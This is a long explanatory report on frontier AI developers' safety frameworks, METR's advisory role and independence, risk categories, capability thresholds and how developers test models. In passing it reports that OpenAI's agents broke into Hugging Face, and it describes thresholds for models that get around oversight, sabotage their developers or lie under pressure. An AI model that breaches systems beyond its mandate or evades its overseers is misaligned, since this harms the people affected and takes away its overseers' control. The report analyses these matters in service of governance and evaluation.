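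OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a separate document for regulators. According to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026), OpenAI wrote this document, the Frontier Governance Framework of late May 2026, to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. In September 2026 it used that framework to class Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

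In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The following month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. Industries such as aviation already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce documentation of this kind before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

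By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It does not appear to have published a finished replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December. During those months, the published policy did not fully describe what OpenAI required of its staff.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026). Ziosi describes the law as a way of generating evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. On this view, a government can learn something useful even from a weak policy, because it can see what the company left out.

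A legal duty to publish a policy also changes what outsiders can infer from a company having one. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, outsiders could infer that it was willing to make commitments its rivals had not made. A developer above California's limits must now publish a policy even if it doesn't take the risks seriously, so outsiders have to judge it by what the policy contains and whether the developer follows it.

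### What a longer list can and cannot show

The growth from one published policy to twelve made it possible to compare developers. It also suggests that a public promise with a deadline can lead companies to publish policies when other companies' examples had not. It is much weaker evidence of how careful those companies are.

The twelve policies differ in scope and method. According to METR, NVIDIA and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophic risks. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, which most of the others do not. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, although setting thresholds was central to what the companies had promised at Seoul.

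The frameworks also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored them and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use at its peers would get 51 percent, almost triple the median score. The typical company could therefore do far better by copying its competitors, but it would still miss about half the marks because no company was doing enough on those points.

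A panel of seven experts graded developers' safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic got the highest mark, a B-. xAI got a D, only slightly better than the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework at all and got that grade largely because of China's rules and standards. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because its grade was based on its August 2025 policy, which it had replaced in December.

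The number of developers with a policy also stays the same when a company weakens its policy. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, but all four are still counted.

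## What outside experts contributed to the drafting

METR's work with Anthropic in 2023 is the earliest case of outside help with a frontier safety policy, and still the best documented. Anthropic's public credit to METR describes roughly what METR helped with, but not which suggestions the company rejected.

Outside help for the other developers is harder to trace. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies covered nine elements, but outside advice on the draft was not one of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, G42, Naver or xAI consulted anyone. It does quote a promise from Magic, a developer of coding models, to build detailed tests for dangerous abilities "based on input from relevant experts" before releasing its frontier models. But this promise concerns tests that Magic had yet to write, and the passage doesn't name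 the experts.

In October 2025, METR published details of its recommendations for OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released, along with OpenAI's follow-up. METR was advising on how to apply an existing policy, but a company could publish the same kind of record for a draft policy. Readers could then see what the advisers asked for and what the company accepted.

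### Advice to companies and governments

In September 2023, METR wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties" on responsible scaling policies. A footnote cites a blog post from Anthropic, a speech by Michelle Donelan (then Britain's technology secretary), and a press release from a California state senator. METR did not say what it had told any of them, but the footnote suggests that it was discussing the idea with politicians as well as a company before any company other than Anthropic had such a policy.

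METR has continued to advise governments. In 2024 it commented on two drafts from American government bodies about managing AI risks, and on a proposed rule that would have required developers to report on their models. It also has a paid contract with the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, to help with methods for assessing whether developers might lose control of their models.

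METR, a small organisation, has advised both on a company's policy and on government guidance that other companies may consult. This probably makes the advice more consistent, but anything METR has overlooked could be missing from both. Agreement between the policy and the guidance is therefore weaker evidence that either is right than it would be if they had different advisers.

### Templates and published guidance

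A company can also use METR's ideas without speaking to METR. The 2023 description linked to a guide with sample wording for each of its five components. METR wrote the guide mainly for developers of the most advanced models but included some advice on much simpler policies for other developers. METR's *Published company policies* now lists two full example drafts, one for developers whose models are behind the frontier.

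In 2023, METR suggested a clause for situations where a cautious company would slow down while reckless competitors carried on. The clause would let a developer continue scaling if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptably high risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment recommended a similar clause and referred readers to METR for more detailed wording.

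Anthropic's first policy also had an emergency exception, but the two organisations were already working together, so the similarity does not show who borrowed from whom. A developer can also copy the template's permission to continue and leave out the duty to tell the authorities that it is no longer being safe.

The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was another public source. The published version came too late for the six companies that answered the government in October 2023, but developers that wrote their first policies in 2024 or 2025 had time to read it. Its influence on them is difficult to measure because anyone can use public guidance without acknowledging it.

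### How expert advice became a threshold

Self-replication is the clearest example of specialists' work becoming policy wording. METR had explored this ability in informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and Anthropic, with advice from METR and Christiano, made it a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards in its policy.

A worry about models spreading across the internet became a list of tasks, and then a score on those tasks. Each step made the idea more precise but narrower. The specialists' knowledge was most useful in choosing the tasks, because these had to be smaller achievements that would warn that a model might be able to spread. Setting the pass mark at 50 percent required a different judgement, about how much warning a company wants. The public credit to METR and Christiano does not show who made that judgement.

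METR's phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" also appears in Magic's policy, as one of four dangers that Magic says would call for strong protections. Magic could have got the phrase from METR directly, from METR's website or from another company, so the shared wording does not prove that Magic consulted METR. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, no longer covered replication by December 2025, when METR's comparison listed the dangers it covered as weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations. Anthropic made that change itself, though METR may well have agreed with it.

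On biological weapons, METR's 2023 page cites biologists who had argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that earlier weapons programmes faced. Turning this argument into a threshold means deciding whom the model would be helping, what they can already do without it, and how much difference it has to make.

OpenAI's policy refers to a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. G42's refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. A biologist can tell a company whether those two people would fail at the same stage of the work. Without a biologist, a company could easily choose a description that sounds precise but doesn't correspond to any difference in the laboratory.

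Specialists may have more influence over the tests than over the wording of the policies. METR notes that biology experts can help design the questions for developers' assessments, and that the model's answers are then compared with experts' answers. A carefully worded threshold will not be much use if the questions cover only the easy steps.

### Who pays METR, and what companies give it

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mostly by donations, including from foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from the European contract. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is no longer a tiny group that would have to close if it lost a company's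 goodwill.

Companies do give METR free tokens, meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by volume, and METR uses a significant amount of them in its tests, research and engineering. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have supplied tokens and access. METR could probably buy the tokens, but unreleased models, internal documents and interviews with staff are available only if the developer agrees.

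Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding rules fit the financial part well. METR's operational independence is more debatable, because its staff now do some of their work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers.

That arrangement began in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In 2023, by contrast, METR could not train GPT-4 further. Anthropic put SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, in a lower tier, where evaluators do narrower work and need approval to publish. SecureBio has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter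 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the periodic public assessment that Anthropic's policy requires.

What an adviser can tell the public depends as much on the terms of publication as on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic did not veto it and made no redactions. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

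OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The table includes the terms for one of those groups, Apollo Research, which is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.

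| Work | What the outsiders could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review |
| METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
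| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings; can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research's four-month assessment of OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

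OpenAI added a restriction that Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This keeps a junior employee's guess from being presented as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that Apollo has no other way to prove.

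### People on both sides

Several of the people who shaped the original idea have since joined AI companies or have close ties to them. Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea in 2023, later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. He was already connected to the company through his marriage to its president. He knew the reasons for the original design as well as almost anyone, which helped with the rewrite. But because he led it, one of the people best qualified to criticize the new text could not do so as an outsider.

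Christiano, the main designer, recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies her as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had concluded. That is a good answer to concerns about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again, after he had joined the board.

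People have also moved in the other direction. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies.

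METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some company staff. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias in what METR writes, but it helps less with private advice on a draft policy, which readers may never see.

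### Do close advisers improve the policies or excuse them?

The argument for close advisers is that useful criticism requires inside knowledge. An outsider who reads only the published policy can point out that a threshold is vague, but someone who has seen the tests can tell the company that a dangerous model would still pass them, and can help write better ones. In March 2026, METR reported several new vulnerabilities after one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. A critic without access probably could not have found them.

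METR has also published criticism of a company it works with, which a captured adviser would be unlikely to do. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that a section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and said it expected the company to change the public report to match. In November, METR concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the company, according to NDTV.

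SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges compares METR to a financial auditor, who would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit. By that standard, Gyges thinks, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

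Gyges was responding to Amodei, who in September 2026 had likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is poor with respect to authority, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the supervisors home, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set the terms of access. Mother Jones likewise described the arrangement as far from the independence standards for bank examiners.

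The charge of capture could be true even if everyone at METR is honest. Advisers who want to be invited back may raise only the objections they think a company will accept. Companies may also prefer advisers who already share their general approach. METR has a particular reason to be sympathetic, since it proposed this kind of policy and presumably wants it to succeed.

METR's critical reviews are good evidence against the stronger form of this charge, that METR simply says what Anthropic wants to hear. They are weaker evidence about its role in drafting policies, because a published review shows where METR and the company disagreed, while with the 2023 policy the public saw only the finished text and the acknowledgement.

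The closest thing to a record of such a disagreement is Christiano's criticism, that October, of Anthropic's tests and of its board's power to change the policy. Although he had designed much of the framework Anthropic was following, he had to raise these objections from outside, after the policy had taken effect.

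## Which risks and capability thresholds the policies cover

Developers mostly agree on which dangers are the worst, but they agree much less on how capable a model must be before each danger requires stronger protections. Two companies testing the same model could reach opposite conclusions because one used the word "reliably" in its threshold and the other used "meaningful".

### The risks each developer covers

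In the table below, Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, and OpenAI's follows the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*. The other rows follow METR's December 2025 comparison, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since revised their policies. "Threshold" means the developer has described a level of ability, or set a test score, for that risk. "Listed" means it names the risk without doing either.

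| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Self-replication | Manipulation | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold (chemical, biological) | – | Threshold | – | – | Threshold |
| OpenAI | Threshold (chemical, biological) | Threshold | Threshold | Under study | Removed April 2025 | Under study |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold (CBRN) | Threshold | Threshold | – | Threshold (exploratory) | Threshold (illustrative) |
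| Microsoft | Threshold (CBRN) | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Threshold (CBRN) | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | – |
| Magic | Threshold (biological) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | – |
| Meta | Threshold (chemical, biological) | Threshold | Considered when testing for other risks | – | – | – |
| G42 | Threshold (biological) | Threshold | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Threshold (test score) | Listed | – | – | – | Threshold (test score) |
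| NVIDIA | Listed (CBRN) | Listed | – | – | Listed | – |
| Naver | Listed (biochemical) | – | – | – | – | Listed |
| Cohere | – | Listed (malware, insecure code) | – | – | – | – |

Eleven of the twelve developers cover biological weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks in some form. Six have a threshold for automated AI research, mainly because it could bring on the other dangers sooner. Anthropic reasons that if models took over AI research, they might improve so fast that every other threat on its list would develop very quickly.

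OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five published criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to repair. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.

Developers also disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic used a similar scale in 2023, but it now reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that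 killed 100 people could therefore meet California's threshold but fall well below the harms that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their policies to prevent.

### Risks that developers dropped or brought back

Self-replication, the ability METR first tested for, has almost disappeared as a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

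OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its older Model Autonomy category and kept a threshold only for AI that improves itself. OpenAI thought its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough, so it put replication in a new group, Research Categories, which covers risks it studies without setting a threshold.

Among the twelve developers in METR's comparison, only Magic still had a replication threshold in December 2025. A model would reach that threshold if it could pay for its own operation through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself, when given its own weights and told to do so.

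OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same April 2025 revision. The company said in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that it would handle the risk in other ways, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also monitor how people used its models after release for signs of violations.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The argument depends heavily on that definition, which counts deaths, grave injuries and financial damage. A model that helped someone steal an election could do enormous harm without killing anyone or causing damage that is easy to measure in money.

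Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025. Version 3.0 of its framework has a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled this threshold exploratory.

OpenAI then brought manipulation back, but only in its document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework covers the same four risks as the European Union's Code of Practice: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes three levels of ability for each of the first three but none for manipulation, so it does not specify how persuasive a model would have to be before OpenAI treated it differently. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release is probably a better response to manipulation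 than testing beforehand.

The main risk missing from Anthropic's policy is cyberattacks. The May 2025 edition listed the ability to carry them out as needing investigation, but declined to set a threshold because stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example if the same abilities helped defenders. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company's Californian framework covers them.

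Nuclear weapons have also become less prominent in some policies. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories. It pointed out that building a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic's May 2025 thresholds covered all four types of CBRN weapon, but its current ones mention only chemical and biological weapons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon still covered all four.

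It is harder to write a threshold for misalignment because the danger depends on what people let the model do. Anthropic's threshold applies to models that its staff rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company could cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more access.

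Google DeepMind's illustrative levels are closer to ordinary capability thresholds. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

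### Policies without thresholds

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies in December 2025. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

Naver names two broad risks, loss of control and misuse, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. METR found that Naver had conditions for stopping a release and a timetable for testing. Cohere concentrates on problems its business customers might plausibly meet, including malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. NVIDIA sorts models into risk categories by ability, intended use and autonomy. Its list of risks ranges from weapons to large-scale unlawful discrimination.

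NVIDIA's approach makes some sense for a company whose models go into many different products, since the same model may be harmless in one and dangerous in another. But none of the three companies has described a capability that would trigger specific protections, so an outsider cannot point to a test result and argue that the company should have acted on it.

METR's count is also fairly generous to the other nine. It includes G42, whose general threshold for biology is that a model "could facilitate biological security threats". Read literally, that might cover a model no more helpful than a good textbook, although G42's policy is more specific elsewhere. The count also includes xAI, whose August 2025 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found xAI's models weaker than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, so the company relied on its ordinary policy of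 refusing harmful requests.

### The biological threshold, part by part

Nearly every developer has written about biological weapons, so this risk is the best test of how much the wording matters. The table breaks down six developers' thresholds for non-experts by whose ability the model raises, what those people become able to do, and what testers compare the model with.

| Developer and date of wording | Whose ability | To do what | Compared with |
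|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science or engineering degree | Make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
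| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios | No generative AI |
| Meta, quoted December 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work, and carry out laboratory procedures consistently | Whether the model "uniquely" enables it |
| Microsoft, quoted December 2025 (High) | Someone with medium skill, such as a science or engineering education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
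| Amazon, quoted December 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools, such as internet search |

In the second column, only Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources rather than their knowledge, so an unemployed virologist and a novice with the same savings would both fall within its threshold. In the third column, OpenAI requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also require that the person can use or deliver it. This difference could matter a great deal, because someone who can grow a dangerous organism may not know how to spread it.

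Four of the developers also have thresholds for help given to experts. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Microsoft's High and Critical levels both cover help to experts with new threats. Meta has scenarios for highly skilled groups, including one in which such a group speeds up work on a new biological agent.

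Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for new weapons more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The current text, from May 2026, concerns a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit for a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic says it chose such teams because they are realistic attackers.

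### One invented model under six policies

Suppose a science graduate with textbooks and the internet but no AI model has a 1 percent chance of making a known biological agent, and a developer builds a model that raises that chance to 5 percent (both figures are invented). Experts would learn nothing new from the model.

The model comes closest to meeting **OpenAI's** threshold. The graduate fits OpenAI's description of a novice, the agent is known, and the threshold requires only making it. It remains unclear whether a 5 percent chance of success counts as "meaningful" assistance that "enables" the graduate. OpenAI could reasonably classify the model as High. It would not be Critical, because it does not help experts and cannot do the work by itself.

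**Microsoft** would probably also classify the model as High, because its definition of that level mentions someone with a science or engineering education. But the level requires "meaningful uplift" in delivering the threat as well as developing it, and the example includes no figure for delivery. The model would not reach Microsoft's Critical level on these facts, because that level covers people with little skill and experts working on new threats.

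**Anthropic's** policy does not settle the question. The graduate is the kind of person it describes, but the model has to help "significantly" with both making and using the weapon, and the weapon needs serious potential for catastrophic damage. Many known agents may not meet that last condition, because they could kill a lot of people without threatening to destabilise the world.

**Google DeepMind** also leaves the question open, but for a different reason. Expected harm depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. If ten graduates tried to make the agent, and each success killed 10,000 people, the model would add 10 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 4,000 expected deaths. If each success killed ten people, it would add four. Both figures assume that everyone who made the agent also managed to release it. Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one of the six that explicitly depends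 on such a forecast, and that forecast could easily affect the result more than the test of the model does.

**Meta** would probably not place the model at its critical level. A graduate who succeeds 5 percent of the time is not doing consistent laboratory work, and the model does not "uniquely" make the attack possible, since the graduate had some chance of success without it. Meta might still place the model at its high or moderate level, because those levels depend on how much the model helps someone towards an attack.

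The model would most clearly fall short of Amazon's threshold, because a 5 percent chance is not reliable. It would also fall short of the threshold the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests, a chance of more than 10 percent.

The answer is not a definite yes under any developer's wording. "Significant" and "meaningful" could refer to the ratio, which is fivefold here, or to the difference, which is four percentage points. If a second model raised the chance from 40 to 44 percent, the difference would be the same but the ratio would be only 1.1. An expert who thinks in ratios would be alarmed by the first model but not the second, although both add the same expected harm on Google DeepMind's measure.

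### What counts as added risk

Most of these thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do, so the same model can get a different result if the basis for comparison changes. Suppose a rival has already released a model that raises the graduate's chance from 1 to 4 percent. The invented model still raises that chance from 1 to 5 percent compared with the tools of 2021, the baseline OpenAI requires, but only from 4 to 5 percent compared with everything now available to the public.

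Amazon's comparison with other public research and tools could produce this smaller figure if Amazon counted a rival's chatbot as a public tool. Its example, internet search, doesn't make clear whether it would. Comparing each new model with those already on the market can miss a large total increase in risk. If ten companies in turn each released a model that added one percentage point to what the last one offered, the graduate's chance would rise from 1 percent to 11, even though no single company had added much.

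Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so later models from other companies do not make its own look safer. The disadvantage is that testers must reconstruct those conditions. It will become harder to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a recent chatbot, or textbooks and websites written without AI help.

Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely" enable an attack makes the comparison especially demanding. On a plain reading, Meta's model does not uniquely enable an attack that someone can already carry out using another company's model. The first company to publish a dangerous model might therefore cross such a threshold, but a second company that published an equally dangerous model would not.

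A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, holding back a second one protects nobody and denies the public its benefits. But a rival's model is harder for attackers to use if the rival sells access, monitors its customers and blocks most questions about weapons. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would remove those obstacles. The argument therefore works only if Meta compares its model with the help an attacker can get from other models with their safeguards in place.

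A developer may also consider added risk when deciding how to handle a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI keeps its thresholds fixed but may adjust the required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

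Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess absolute risk, meaning all the danger that remains after its safeguards, whatever other companies are doing. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Readers of a report should be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one whose rivals are also dangerous.

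### Descriptions and numbers

Most developers describe their thresholds in words. Microsoft says this gives it flexibility across models and uses while understanding of the risks is still developing. Anthropic found in 2024 that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be triggered well before a model reached the level that concerned the company. A good description still applies when the tests change, but it leaves the company to decide what a word like "significant" means after seeing the results.

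xAI used numbers. Its August 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. xAI wrote the set of questions with SecureBio. For loss of control, it used a test called MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model could be released if it was dishonest less than half the time.

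Anyone who has the questions and access to the model can easily check these limits. A score of 1 in 10 is a failure, and executives cannot dispute that by arguing that the result is not "meaningful". But the biology questions belonged to an internal test, so the public could not repeat it. The limits also measure the wrong thing for a capability threshold, because a model that knew how to make every weapon in the test could pass by refusing to discuss them. The MASK limit is also very lax, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

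Magic's descriptions of dangerous abilities include figures for attackers' costs and resources. One sign of a dangerous hacking model is that it makes finding new security holes at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Another is that it would give someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, given three months and $1 million of computing. An outsider can check whether Magic's testers assumed the right budget, but not how large a chance counts as substantial.

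Thresholds for automated research also use numbers. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company would also count the threshold as reached if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if a normal year tripled both computing power and the efficiency of the methods, that would be a ninefold improvement, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

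OpenAI's Critical level in this area includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Both definitions are much more precise than "dramatic acceleration". But a company still has to work out how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and Anthropic admits that its threshold has been hard to turn into something it can measure.

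OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress.

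Companies could compare perplexity fairly if they all used the same text and adjusted for how their models split it into pieces. A shared figure would also avoid differences in wording between developers. But perplexity measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help the science graduate. OpenAI would also make progress beyond the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which perplexity does not measure.

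## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

No single measurement shows whether a model would "significantly" help a science graduate make a weapon. The developer's staff have to choose tests, elicit the model's best performance on them, write up the results and submit them to someone with the authority to decide. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions at any of these steps.

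### From a test to a ruling

Developers usually start with quick tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and set a score for each that suggests a model may be near a threshold. When a model reaches that score, OpenAI can move on to slower work, such as having specialists try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also began with a quick check, and a new model could skip the full tests if it was not notably more capable than the last fully tested one.

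Testers then have to bring out the model's best performance. In chain-of-thought prompting, they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. In best-of-N sampling, they give it the same task N times and keep the best attempt. A model that solves a task on 10 percent of its attempts has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can recognise a good answer can run the model ten times, so a tester who runs it once will underestimate the danger.

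In METR's December 2025 comparison, seven of the twelve policies covered elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, and nine covered how often the developer would test. A developer may elicit thoroughly without having promised to. But if its policy doesn't mention elicitation, the developer can comply with it even when a model scores low only because the test failed to draw out its capabilities.

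Developers can also set an alert level below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks, but not the Critical Capability Level. The alert meant that a later version might reach that threshold within months, so the company had to start preparing.

The results go into an internal report. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision based on this report. At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

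### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy required tests for the next level of dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. For example, a method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools.

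A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic also promised a buffer. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning at the level of ability a model reaches with a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and doesn't test it again until 396, four times as much. The second test then triggers the warning while the model is still well short of 600.

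This works only if the buffer is sixfold. If the tests were harder than Anthropic thought, and the warning threshold at 100 units left only a threefold margin, the model would become dangerous at 300 units and nobody would test it again until 396.

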